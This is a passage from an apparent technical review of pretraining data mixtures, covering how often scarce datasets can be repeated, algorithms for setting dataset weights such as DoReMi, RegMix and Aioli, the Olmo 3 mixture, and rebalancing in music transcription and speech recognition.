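Sedova and colleagues compared these options with models of about 100 million parameters. The top 1% of pages contained 26 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best loss was 2.80 with these pages and 2.33 with pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

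When the researchers cut every set to the same size, the strictest filter gave the best results throughout training. The top 1% had therefore done badly because it contained too little text, not because the filter had picked the wrong pages. The best cut-off also depended on the length of the training run. Pages between the 95th and 99th percentiles were best up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which the broader set gave better results. With ten times as much text in every set, the narrower set stayed ahead for all 30 billion tokens.

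### The effective-data formula

To predict the best share, Sedova and colleagues extended Muennighoff's formula to mixtures. It applies when the model goes over the target text at least once:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_target × (1 + ρ(r))

ρ(r) = r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

The terms are:

- **(1 − h) × D_total** is the number of generic tokens. They all count in full, because none of them repeats.
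- **D_target × (1 + ρ(r))** is the fresh-text equivalent of the repeated target text. The first pass counts in full and each later pass counts for less. The total can never exceed 1 + r₁ times the size of the dataset, where r₁ is a fitted constant.
- **τ** is the value of a target token relative to a generic one, judged by how much it lowers the target loss.

The predicted target loss is

L = E + A / D_eff^α + γ × h

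E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, A and α describe how quickly more data reduces the rest, and γ × h is a penalty that grows with the target's share.

The table applies this to the developer with 50 million target tokens and a budget of 10 billion, using the value of 15 for r₁ from the single-corpus experiments.

| Passes | Target share | Fresh-text equivalent of the target | Generic tokens |
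|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50 million | 9.95 billion |
| 4 | 2% | 186 million | 9.8 billion |
| 15 | 7.5% | 505 million | 9.25 billion |
| 30 | 15% | 692 million | 8.5 billion |

Going from one pass to four adds the equivalent of 136 million target tokens and removes 150 million generic ones. Ignoring the penalty, this helps if a target token is at least 1.1 times as useful as a generic one. Going from 15 passes to 30 adds the equivalent of 187 million target tokens and removes 750 million generic ones, so a target token would have to be about four times as useful. The best share of target data is the point where the gain from adding target tokens equals the loss from removing generic ones.

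The researchers fitted the formula to the first half of each German training run and tested it on the second half. When they gave more weight to runs with much repetition, the formula explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 78% for a version that counted repeated tokens as new. For quality-filtered text, the figures were 71% and 14%.

Choosing a share is harder than predicting a loss. With the formula's recommended share, the median run wasted 26% of its training tokens, meaning that the best share would have reached the same loss with 26% fewer tokens. The version of the formula that ignored repetition wasted 88%. When the researchers used smaller models to predict the best German share for the 539-million-parameter model, even the full formula wasted 58%.

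The formula also fails to predict that loss can rise late in training. If the share stays fixed, D_eff always grows as training continues, so the predicted loss always falls. In the real runs with a high share, the loss eventually rose. The formula can help in choosing a share for a planned budget, but not in detecting that a run has gone on too long.

### Trial runs that repeat too little

Developers often choose a mixture by comparing several proportions of the datasets in short training runs. Methods that predict the best mixture from these runs generally ignore repetition. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the resulting problem in *Repetition Mismatch*, using web text and WikiText, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles.

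WikiText has 117 million tokens, and the full run had 3.74 billion. At a 15% share, the model goes over WikiText 4.8 times in the full run but sees only about 30% of it in a trial one-sixteenth as long. Even a trial on WikiText alone goes over it just twice. Overfitting has no time to appear, so choosing the share from the trial results in far too much WikiText.

The solution is to shrink the datasets along with the run. If the developer keeps 1/S of every dataset and trains for 1/S of the tokens, the repetition count is

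(h × D_total / S) / (D_target / S) = h × D_total / D_target

which is the same as in the full run. The developers of MiniMax-01, a large language model, had already used this procedure, but Zhou and colleagues were the first to isolate its effect on repetition. The table shows the WikiText share that gave the lowest loss on new WikiText articles in each kind of run.

| Parameters | Full run | Short trial, full datasets | Short trial, shrunken datasets |
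|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 75% | 100% | 20% |
| 124 million | 35% | 100% | 15% |
| 345 million | 20% | 95% | 10% |
| 757 million | 15% | 90% | 10% |
| 1.17 billion | 15% | 100% | 5% |

For the largest model, shrinking the datasets reduced the error in the share from 0.85 to 0.10. Shrinking them reduced the error from 0.70 to 0.15 when abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, replaced WikiText.

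An error of 0.10 still matters when the right share is 15%, because a developer who followed the trial and gave WikiText 5% would repeat it 1.6 times instead of 4.8. In the full run, even a 10% share was measurably worse than 15%. The shrunken trials also gave too low a share for WikiText every time. The procedure shrinks the data but not the model, so the model has fewer distinct tokens for its size and probably overfits after fewer passes. For the smallest model, which did best with 24 passes in the full run, this made the shrunken trial less accurate than the ordinary one.

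Instead of shrinking the datasets, a developer can run two ordinary trials, one twice as long as the other, and extrapolate the trend in the best repetition count to the full run. For the largest model, this gave an error of 0.09 for WikiText and 0.13 for PubMed, about as good as one shrunken trial. The main advantage of shrinking is that it takes fewer tokens: for each share tested, one shrunken trial uses 6% of the tokens in the full run, while the two ordinary trials together use 19%. Comparing ten shares would therefore take about 60% of the tokens in a full run with shrunken trials, or nearly two full runs' worth with ordinary ones.

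### The best count for a larger model

Developers can also save computation by running their trials on a smaller model. Whether the best repetition count carries over to a larger model depends on what else changes with model size, such as the length of training. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained larger models for proportionally longer, while Zhou's team kept the length the same.

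| Study | Held constant across model sizes | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Total training tokens | Falls from 24 (30 million parameters) to 5 (1.17 billion) |
| Wang and Kanamori | Target share, at 80% | Falls from 48 (35 million parameters) to 8 (520 million) |
| Li, Gu and colleagues | Training tokens per parameter | Rises slightly, within a range of about 3 to 6 |

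The first row is for WikiText and the second for medical papers from PubMed. When the amount of training is fixed, larger models overfit earlier, as Chung's team also found with Yoruba. When training grows with model size, the supply of generic text also grows, and the best number of repetitions no longer falls.

In the German experiments too, larger models did best with fewer passes when runs were equally long. But Sedova and colleagues also report that the best share of training data to draw from 50 million German tokens was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. They trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter. If both shares are for complete runs, the best number of passes barely changed, from about 19 to about 20. The larger model's best number may be higher, since the experiment stopped at about 20.

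Li, Gu and colleagues suggest finding the best number of repetitions with a small model and treating it as a safe minimum for a larger model trained on as many tokens per parameter. In their experiments, larger models had more distinct target text, because that text always made up between a fortieth and a tenth of the training run. The suggestion is therefore less certain to hold for a developer with one fixed dataset, who has no more target text to give a larger model.

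The size of the dataset relative to the run may also explain why their best repetition counts are so much lower than 15 to 20. If the target text is a tenth of the run, 10 passes over it would leave no room for generic text. In one set of Sedova's experiments, the best count was about 30 when the scarce text was 1/250 of the run but stayed below 7 when it was a tenth. But dataset size made almost no difference within the narrower range that Li, Gu and colleagues tested.

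The kind of text mattered more. The best repetition count was 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. Text with a lower loss could take more repetition, but the correlation of −0.94 is based on only four kinds of text. In a separate test, the researchers kept the target share fixed and replaced distinct text with repeated text. Four passes over mathematics were nearly as good as four times as much distinct mathematics, but results for Wikipedia got clearly worse after two passes, so the four-pass rule does not hold for all text.

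The learning rate also affects how many times data can be repeated. Models tolerated the most repetition when the learning rate stayed constant and less when it began to fall early in training, perhaps because small steps let a model fit repeated examples more closely. The German and Arabic experiments both used a constant rate, so developers who lower the rate during training, as many do, can probably repeat their data somewhat fewer times.

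### Choosing a shortlist

Small models can still narrow the choice when the best count changes with size. Wang and Kanamori always gave the target 80% of the mixture, so more passes also meant more generic text and a longer run. They tested seven counts from 4 to 48 and made a shortlist for a larger model as follows:

1. Train models with 35 million, 50 million and 80 million parameters at each count.
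2. For each model size, calculate how far the loss at each count is above the lowest loss.
3. For each count, fit a line to show how this gap changes with the logarithm of model size, and extend it to the larger model. Repeat this with resampled training runs and average the predictions.
4. Keep the three counts with the smallest predicted gaps.

For the model with 520 million parameters, the method shortlisted 4, 8 and 12 passes for PubMed and 8, 12 and 16 for a collection of court decisions. Both shortlists included the best count, which was 8 for PubMed and 12 for the court decisions. Reusing the best count from the 80-million-parameter model would have raised the loss by 0.85 for PubMed and 2.49 for the court decisions. Including the small models, the method would need about a third as much computation as testing all seven counts on the large model.

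But a fixed list of 8, 12 and 32 passes would also have contained both answers, without any small models. The shortlists also worked at 200 million parameters, but the fixed list did equally well there. With only two datasets, it is hard to tell how much the extrapolation adds to a reasonable guess.

The larger model's training was unusually short in these results. At 8 passes, the 520-million-parameter model had trained on a billion tokens, about two per parameter. The cause of the overfitting is also uncertain. In experiments with smaller models, the loss on generic text kept falling while the target loss rose. Wang and Kanamori therefore do not attribute the rise to memorisation, since their design changes repetition, generic text and training length together.

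### Adding English or tuning the training settings

A developer with little target text could also leave out generic text and try to prevent overfitting in other ways, such as weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at each step and so discourages memorisation. Jeha and colleagues compared the two approaches in about 1,000 training runs with 200 million tokens of Arabic. They either mixed in English or searched 25 combinations of weight decay and learning rate for each model size. The table shows how much each approach reduced the loss on new Arabic text.

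| Parameters | Adding English | Tuning the settings | Best Arabic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 5.7% | 1.2% | 33% |
| 600 million | 8.7% | 0.9% | 14% |
| 1.43 billion | 12.9% | 3.1% | 10% |

A model with 600 million parameters trained on Arabic and English had a lower Arabic loss than a tuned Arabic-only model more than twice its size. Adding English gave no benefit at 150 million parameters, because the model was too small to overfit the Arabic much. Longpre's team found less transfer on average between languages with different scripts, so a language closer to Arabic might help more than English did.

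The bilingual and Arabic-only models trained on different numbers of tokens at some model sizes. At 1.43 billion parameters, a full bilingual run used 97 billion tokens, while the Arabic-only runs stopped at 20 billion, or 100 passes. At 380 million parameters, the bilingual run was shorter. Longer training may therefore explain some of the growth in the benefit. Extending the Arabic-only runs would probably not have closed the gap, since those models were already overfitting, but a developer would still have to pay for the additional computation in the longer bilingual run.

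The researchers also estimated how much more distinct Arabic text an Arabic-only model would need to match the bilingual one. To match its loss, the model would need 2.1 times as much at 380 million parameters and 3.2 times as much at 1.43 billion. To match its score on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions translated into Arabic, it would need 2.0 and 8.1 times as much, respectively. With both English and tuned settings, the figure for the largest model was 13.4.

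That last figure is probably too high. It corresponds to 2.7 billion Arabic tokens, but the largest Arabic dataset in the experiment had 2 billion. A model trained on that dataset scored 0.6 points higher than the bilingual one, which suggests a figure somewhat below 10. Still, adding English substantially improved the largest model's best test score, from 33.6% with Arabic alone to 41.4%. Guessing would give 25%.

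Jeha and colleagues suggest that the English text supplied facts missing from the 200 million Arabic tokens. Such facts help with science questions but hardly affect the loss on ordinary Arabic text. If so, developers who choose a mixture by its target loss may include too little generic text. The evidence comes from a single test, though, and its questions were originally written in English, so they may favour knowledge from English sources.

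### More than one scarce dataset

Most of these experiments repeat one dataset, while a real mixture may contain dozens of scarce ones. Sedova and colleagues tested two, Wikipedia and scientific papers, with a model of 101 million parameters. Sampling in proportion to dataset size gave a lower average loss than sampling equally when both datasets were very small, but equal sampling did better when there was more of both. Equal sampling repeats the smaller dataset more, which does the most harm when text is scarcest.

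Choosing the number of passes separately for each dataset beat the best proportional mixture, but did not match models trained on generic text and just one of the two datasets. The formula fitted to German and English gave 35 passes for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers, based on the size of each dataset. A wide range of counts did almost as well as the best. If this holds for larger pools, developers could set a count for each dataset without testing every combination.

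Zhou and colleagues found that their trial runs were less reliable when two datasets were scarce. With WikiText, PubMed and web text, using one scaled-down trial led to a choice of 85% web text for the 757-million-parameter model, when the best share was 65%. Adding a second trial and extrapolating the trend gave the right mixture. For the 124-million-parameter model, getting close to the best loss took four trials, which together used nearly as much compute as one full run for each mixture tested.

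Neither team tested three or more scarce datasets at once, or scarce datasets that overlap or help one another. Their models were also far smaller than current leading models, with at most 805 million parameters in Sedova's experiments and 1.17 billion in Zhou's. Both teams chose the best mixture by its loss on the scarce text, so that mixture may not be the best for other tasks. In the German experiments, for instance, a larger share of German raised scores on German tests but lowered them on the English versions.

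## Mixture weights chosen by an algorithm

Size caps, temperature sampling and UniMax set each dataset's share of the mixture from dataset sizes alone. Two datasets of equal size get equal shares, even if a model can learn one from a few examples and the other is varied and useful for other tasks.

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of further training on a small language model that had trained for 2,000 steps on equal amounts of computer code and web text. Another 100 steps on code would lower the loss on code by 0.148 and raise the loss on web text by 0.013. Another 100 steps on web text would lower the loss on code by 0.011 and the loss on web text by 0.087. Code therefore had the larger total benefit at that point, but web text was slightly ahead by step 4,000, a change that no formula based on dataset size could predict.

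Several algorithms estimate these effects from trial runs and set the shares accordingly.

### Training for the worst-off dataset

Ordinary training minimises an average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group the model handles worst:

min over θ of max over α of (α₁L₁(θ) + α₂L₂(θ) + … + αₖLₖ(θ))

θ is the model's parameters, Lᵢ is the loss on group i, and the weights αᵢ are at least zero and sum to 1. For any model, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm shifts a little weight towards high-loss groups at each step while the model trains on the weighted loss.

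Raw losses are a poor guide for text, because some text stays hard to predict however long a model trains on it. A dataset of near-random strings would absorb most of the weight and teach the model nothing. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, therefore subtract the loss of a reference model. The difference, called the excess loss, estimates how much the model still has to learn. Their method works as follows:

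1. Train a small reference model on the default shares.
2. Start training a proxy model of the same size, with equal weights on all datasets. Draw every batch equally from all of them.
3. At each step, subtract the reference model's loss on each token from the proxy's, and replace negative results with zero. The average over a dataset's tokens is its excess loss, λᵢ.
4. Multiply each dataset's weight by exp(η × λᵢ), where η sets the size of the change. Rescale the weights to sum to 1, then blend in 0.1% of equal weights so that none reaches zero.
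5. Multiply each dataset's loss by its new weight and update the proxy.
6. When training ends, average the weights over all steps. Discard the proxy and train the large model with these averages as its shares.

With η = 1, the value Xie's team used, three equally weighted datasets with excess losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 would move to weights of about 44%, 29% and 27% in one step.

The researchers tested DoReMi on the Pile, a collection of 22 text datasets. The Pile's creators had set its default shares by judgement. The reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters each, and the final model had 8 billion. Training the two smaller models took 8% of the computation used to train the final model. The table shows some of the shares.

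| Dataset | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| PhilPapers (philosophy papers) | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Enron emails | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The large model's loss fell on all 22 datasets, including those that lost nearly all their share of the training mix. The average loss fell from 1.64 to 1.40 and the worst from 1.71 to 1.46. Average accuracy on five tests rose by 6.5 points, and the model matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

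A model got better at arXiv papers even though it saw only a thirtieth as many of them. Xie and colleagues suggest that models need few examples of text that is either very predictable or close to random. Cutting both kinds frees training time for datasets of medium difficulty, and what the model learns from those transfers to the others.

The weights are less stable than these results imply. A proxy with 1 billion parameters put the most extra weight on a different web dataset, OpenWebText2, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained with its weights had an average loss of 1.54. The proxy did worse than an ordinary model of its size on all 22 datasets. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because the weights multiply the losses when training the proxy, but change how often examples are drawn when training the final model. This would fit the finding by Li's team that upweighting gives noisier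 gradients than upsampling.

### Predicting loss from shares

Another approach is to train many small models on different mixtures and fit a function that predicts loss from the shares. A method called Data Mixing Laws uses this function for the loss on dataset i:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + bᵢ × exp(−(Aᵢ₁p₁ + Aᵢ₂p₂ + … + Aᵢₘpₘ))

Here pⱼ is the share of dataset j, cᵢ and bᵢ are constants, and Aᵢⱼ measures how much training on j helps with i. A negative Aᵢⱼ means interference. Suppose there are two datasets, and the smaller one has c = 2, b = 1, A = 5 for its own share and A = 1 for the other dataset's share. Raising the smaller dataset's share from 1% to 10% would lower its predicted loss from 2.35 to 2.25. With m datasets, fitting the formula takes at least m + 1 training runs.

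The function usually fits well. Across six collections of datasets, Chen, Hu and colleagues found that it explained 99% of the variation in loss on average. But with two datasets, the predicted loss can only rise or only fall as one dataset's share grows, so the function cannot fit a loss that falls and then rises, as happens when a model overfits a repeated dataset. In one pair, books and web text, the loss on books began to rise once books had too large a share, and the function explained only 56% of the variation.

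In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) make fewer assumptions about the function's shape. They trained 512 models with 1 million parameters for 1 billion tokens each, using random mixtures of 17 Pile datasets. They then fitted a set of decision trees to predict the loss, used the trees to score simulated mixtures, and averaged the 100 best. Scoring a million mixtures takes less than 10 seconds on an ordinary processor.

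RegMix depends on mixtures ranking in the same order for small and large models. Liu and colleagues checked this with 64 models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture for 25 billion tokens. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97, and the mixture predicted to be best gave the lowest loss of the 64. The small runs together used about 2% of the computation of one large run. RegMix matched or beat DoReMi with a tenth of the computation.

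In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) compared types of function to fit to the trial runs. They split a web corpus into 24 topics and used each type to choose a mixture for a model with 1 billion parameters. The best type depended on the number of trial runs, which may be why earlier papers favoured different types. With at least three runs per dataset, the exponential function did best, while decision trees needed more than 118 runs to fit well.

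They also found that models with 1 million parameters ranked mixtures unreliably. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with those of larger models, against 0.89 or more for models with at least 15 million parameters. The model in RegMix's public code has closer to 15 million parameters, so this finding only appears to contradict RegMix.

### Learned weights against equal shares

All of these methods beat a default mixture. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested whether the methods also beat stratified sampling, which here means giving every dataset an equal share and needs no trial runs. They used SlimPajama, a collection of seven datasets: arXiv papers, books, two web corpora, GitHub code, the question site StackExchange, and Wikipedia. They made six training pools from these datasets (three pairs, two sets of three, and all seven) and trained models with 160 million parameters on each pool.

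The comparison included a grid search, which tries ten mixtures and keeps the best, and the algorithms Skill-It and DoGE. Skill-It first trains a model on each dataset alone to see how that affects performance on the others, then adjusts the shares during the final run. DoGE trains a proxy model and favours datasets whose gradients point the same way as the average gradient over all datasets. Aioli is the researchers' own method.

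The table shows the change in perplexity compared with equal shares, averaged over datasets. Negative numbers are improvements. With equal shares, perplexity ranged from 16.5 to 47.2 across pools.

| Method | Extra full-length runs | Pools improved, of 6 | Best change | Worst change | All seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 10 | 4 | −0.65 | +0.49 | +0.49 |
| Data Mixing Laws | 10 | 4 | −0.64 | +1.64 | +1.64 |
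| Skill-It | 2 to 7 | 5 | −0.73 | +0.55 | −0.18 |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 | −0.39 | +6.90 | +0.70 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 | −0.68 | +1.84 | +0.95 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 | −0.24 |

The five methods other than Aioli beat equal shares in 17 of 30 cases, and their worst failures were much larger than their best gains. Of the five, only Skill-It helped with all seven datasets.

Equal shares had an advantage because the score also counted every dataset equally. The runs were also short, at most about 655 million tokens, which left little time for overfitting. With a dataset as small as C in the earlier examples, equal shares would be a much weaker baseline. Still, the result fits one of DoReMi's own experiments, on a second collection, where one round of DoReMi only matched the accuracy of equal shares. A second round, which trained the reference model on the first round's shares, did about as well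 as shares tuned on the test tasks.

Shorter trial runs made the learned shares worse. When Chen, Hu and colleagues limited the extra training for each method to half a run, all five methods did worse than equal shares on the full collection. Data Mixing Laws, for example, reached a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for equal shares. Zhou's team showed that short trials are even riskier with scarce datasets because the trials repeat them too little.

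### Why the weights go wrong

Chen, Hu and colleagues show that Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE all implicitly assume that, over a short stretch of training, each dataset's loss changes linearly with the datasets' shares of the mixture. That assumption held up well, explaining 95% of the variation on average. The errors were in the methods' estimates of how much each dataset helps the others.

DoReMi, for instance, raises a dataset's weight only because of that dataset's own loss, and ignores transfer. In one test with arXiv papers and StackExchange, the estimated effects were:

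| Training on | Fall in arXiv loss | Fall in StackExchange loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 0.249 | 0.025 | 0.274 |
| StackExchange | 0.058 | 0.224 | 0.282 |

StackExchange should get slightly more weight than arXiv because training on it helps with arXiv more than training on arXiv helps with StackExchange. When the estimate left out this transfer, arXiv came out higher, at 0.284 to 0.238.

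Aioli measures the effects during the final run. It divides training into 20 rounds and starts each with short bursts that favour one dataset at a time. It uses the changes in loss to estimate the whole table of effects, then raises the shares of datasets with high total effects for the rest of the round.

Missing transfer cannot be the whole explanation, though. A version of Aioli that ignored transfer still beat equal shares on all six pools, by an average of 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the full method. DoReMi lost to equal shares on all three pools that contained GitHub code and on no others. The researchers list its shares for one run on each of these three pools, and in those runs it gave code 86%, 71% and 47% of the mixture. In the first of those pools, the grid search chose 30%. So excess loss seems to have been a bad measure of how much the model could gain from code.

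Aioli's own success is modest. On the full collection, its average shares were all between 14.0% and 14.4%, so it stayed close to equal sampling. The researchers also tuned its settings separately for each pool, while DoReMi had one setting throughout.

Lower perplexity did not lead to higher test scores either. Data Mixing Laws had the worst perplexity on the full collection but the best average accuracy on eight tests (33.3%, against 30.5% for equal shares). It achieved that accuracy despite giving no weight to books, GitHub and one web corpus. Nearly all of the lead comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which a weak model can gain many points by switching the answer it usually gives. Without BoolQ, all seven methods average between 29.1% and 29.8%, too close for these tests to rank them.

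### Recomputing shares when datasets change

These methods assume a fixed list of datasets, but developers add, remove, split and revise datasets for months. Repeating all the trial runs after every change takes a lot of compute. Chen, Murray and colleagues instead keep the old proportions among the unchanged datasets and treat them as one combined dataset.

Suppose three datasets have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the developer adds a fourth. The developer only has to use trial runs to find the split between the old mixture and the new dataset. If the best split is 40% old mixture and 60% new dataset, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

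The researchers tested this on a web corpus with 24 topics that grew to 64 datasets through five changes. They scored models with 1 billion parameters on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, and compared the results with those from proportional sampling.

| Method | Trial runs | Improvement over proportional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute all shares, many runs | 832 | 12.2% |
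| Recompute all shares, fewer runs | roughly 216 to 272 | 10.8% |
| Keep proportions of all unchanged datasets | 216 | 11.6% |
| Keep most proportions, recompute closely related datasets | 272 | 12.0% |

Keeping the old proportions does little harm if the best proportions have barely changed, or if the old and new datasets affect different tasks. When the researchers added a collection of code, they also recomputed the share of web pages about software development, because both affect scores on the coding tests.

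This procedure can leave a small dataset with too small a share, because its share shrinks with the rest of the old mixture whenever a new dataset takes a large one. In the example above, a dataset that had 1% would end up with 0.4%, and no trial run would test whether that was enough.

### The mixture behind Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used this approach for Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Its developers trained about five models for every dataset, each with 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens, and fitted a separate function for each test task. The first round covered web topics and the split between sources, the second covered programming languages, and the third covered the topics of academic PDFs, which arrived late.

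They also limited repetition to between about four and seven passes. In experiments by Chen, Murray and colleagues, such a limit worked best when applied only in choosing the final mixture and not to the trial mixtures, probably because restricted trials cover too few options.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of available text | Share of mixture | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
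| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Web pages with mathematics | 34 billion | 0.37% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| ArXiv papers | 21 billion | 0.23% | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The mixture gave mathematics seven times its proportional share but did not boost Wikipedia and Wikibooks, the smallest source, which temperature sampling would have boosted most. Within web pages, it favoured science and software development. The developers also sampled by quality within each topic, repeating the best pages up to seven times and dropping the worst, so the number of passes varied widely around the average of 0.55.

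In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, the new mix of web topics lowered the average loss on correct answers by 0.056 bits per byte. Of 54 tasks, 13 got worse, none by more than 0.035. The new mix of programming languages, with more Python and less Java, modestly improved results on all but two coding tests. Both mixes were compared with proportional sampling, so the results do not show that weights chosen through trial runs beat a well-chosen cap or temperature.

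The developers also changed which tests the procedure optimised for. Emphasising question answering, mathematics or code produced different mixtures, and each improved performance on the chosen skill.

### When a low-resource task counts

Whether an algorithm protects a small dataset's share of the mixture depends mostly on what the algorithm minimises. In its main experiments, RegMix minimised the loss on one web dataset, Pile-CC, so philosophy papers could be given weight only if training on them helped the model predict web pages.

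An average over many tasks is a broader target, but maximizing it can still make the model much worse at one of them. With 52 equally weighted tasks, an improvement of 0.01 on each of 51 outweighs a loss of 0.5 on the last. A task missing from the average has no weight, so if none of the tasks is in Swahili, the algorithm gives a Swahili dataset no credit for teaching the model Swahili, however much text the developer has collected.

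DoReMi's worst-case objective gives small datasets more protection. It increased the shares of all eight Pile datasets that had default shares below 1%, raising their total from 3.9% to 12.6% of the mixture. But when the proxy and final models were the same size, between 280 million and 1 billion parameters, the loss improved on an average of only 18 of the 22 datasets.

The excess loss can also fail to show that a tiny dataset needs more weight. A reference model trained on default shares may have learned almost nothing from such a dataset. The proxy, which draws equally from every dataset, soon does better on it, and the excess loss falls towards zero although both models are poor. The small Pile datasets still gained share, but even the smallest had a default share of 0.27%, about 27 times that of C.

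DoReMi doesn't limit repetition either. Liu and colleagues list PhilPapers at about 5 gigabytes, or roughly 1.3 billion tokens. DoReMi gives it 2.7% of the training mixture, so the run by Xie's team would go through it about twice, and a run as long as Olmo 3's would go through it more than 100 times.

A developer who cares about a low-resource task therefore has to include it in the objective, with its own test examples and enough weight to affect the result. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained on arXiv papers, books and code but measured only the loss on StackExchange, which was not in the mixture. With that loss as the objective, every algorithm they tested beat equal shares, which had a perplexity of 39.6, by 4.0 to 7.6 points. These gains are far larger than any in their main comparison.

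The trial runs also have to include enough of the small dataset to show its effect. Both RegMix and Olmix draw trial mixtures that match the natural proportions on average, so a dataset with 0.01% of the text rarely gets a noticeable share. Olmix also adds a penalty for moving away from the natural proportions. The penalty improved the final models because the predictions are noisy, but it also pulls small datasets back towards their tiny natural shares.

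Since Chen, Murray and colleagues predict the loss on each task separately, a developer could replace the plain average with a stricter rule, such as rejecting any mixture whose predicted loss on the low-resource task is too high. The rule would be only as reliable as the prediction for that task.

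## Reports from speech, music and robotics

Text datasets can differ greatly in size and subject, but a language model processes all of them as strings of tokens. Audio and robot datasets often differ in more basic ways. One music dataset may contain synthesised pop songs and another may contain live string quartets. One robot may have a single arm and a fixed camera, while another has two arms with a camera on each wrist. Training on one such dataset may help less with another than it would for text, and a dataset's size may be a worse guide to how useful it is.

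Many developers in these fields rebalance their data, but few have tested whether it helps.

### Music transcription

Gardner, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *MT3*, trained one model on six datasets to transcribe recordings into notes. They used temperature sampling with an exponent of 0.3 (T = 3.33), following mT5. The shares in the table follow from this rule if dataset size is measured in hours of audio. The F1 scores run from 0 to 1, and a note counts as correct only if its pitch, start time and end time are all correct.

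| Dataset | Hours | Proportional share | Share with exponent 0.3 | F1, trained on this dataset alone | F1, trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slakh2100 (synthesised, many instruments) | 969 | 55% | 32% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Cerberus4 (synthesised, four instruments) | 543 | 31% | 27% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| MAESTRO (piano) | 199 | 11% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MusicNet (classical) | 34 | 1.9% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
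| GuitarSet (guitar) | 3 | 0.2% | 5.6% | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| URMP (classical ensembles) | 1.3 | 0.07% | 4.4% | 0.16 | 0.58 |

The three smallest datasets improved the most, and only piano got worse. The joint model trained for about twice as many steps as the single-dataset models, but those converged much faster, so the extra steps probably explain little of the gain.

This is good evidence for pooling the datasets, but not for the choice of exponent, because Gardner and colleagues tested only one. In translation experiments by Arivazhagan and colleagues, pooling with proportional sampling nearly halved the scores of the smallest languages. Proportional sampling might have hurt URMP too, but a run with T = 1 would be needed to find out.

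The researchers also tested the model on datasets left out of its training. On a looser score that checks only which pitches are sounding at each moment, a model that had never trained on URMP scored 0.76 on it, while the model trained on URMP alone scored 0.49. By this measure, the other datasets helped more than URMP's own hour of audio. But when notes also had to have the right timing and instrument, scores on left-out datasets were only 0.02 to 0.28. Slakh2100 and Cerberus4 are the only datasets with bass and synthesiser, for example, so no rebalancing of the other four could teach a model to recognise those instruments.

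Leaving out both synthesised datasets removed 86% of the audio and, by the calculation used in the table, raised URMP's share from 4.4% to about 11%. Yet URMP's score on the strict measure was 0.42, compared with 0.50 without MAESTRO and 0.53 without GuitarSet. MusicNet and GuitarSet also did slightly worse without the synthesised music, so the largest datasets improved results on the smallest ones. A dataset's similarity to URMP mattered as well as its size. Leaving out MusicNet's 34 hours of classical music lowered URMP's score to 0.47, nearly as much as leaving out 1,512 hours of synthesised music.

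Some of the small datasets also seem to have inaccurate labels, which upsampling repeats. Scores on MusicNet and URMP kept rising as Gardner and colleagues allowed larger timing errors, while scores on the better-labelled datasets levelled off.

### Speech recognition in Singapore

Dang and Ngo fine-tuned their Polyglot-Lion models on English, Mandarin, Tamil and Malay, and copied the smaller datasets until each language supplied 25% of the utterances. Before the copying, English and Mandarin together supplied about 71% and Malay 4%.

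The table averages their published error rates by language. An error rate is the percentage of words, or characters for Mandarin, that a model gets wrong, and it can exceed 100% because a model can also insert words that nobody said. MERaLiON-2 is a 10-billion-parameter specialist model for Singapore.

| Language | Original model, 1.7 billion parameters | After balanced fine-tuning | MERaLiON-2 |
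|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Mandarin | 5.1 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Tamil | 141.6 | 30.8 | 25.5 |
| Malay | 24.9 | 15.7 | 17.2 |
| Average over 12 tests | 53.8 | 14.9 | 14.3 |

The fine-tuned model nearly matched MERaLiON-2, with an estimated training cost of $81 against MERaLiON-2's $18,862. But no comparison in the paper separates the effect of balancing from the effect of fine-tuning, because the original model was not fine-tuned and MERaLiON-2 differs in size, design and training data.

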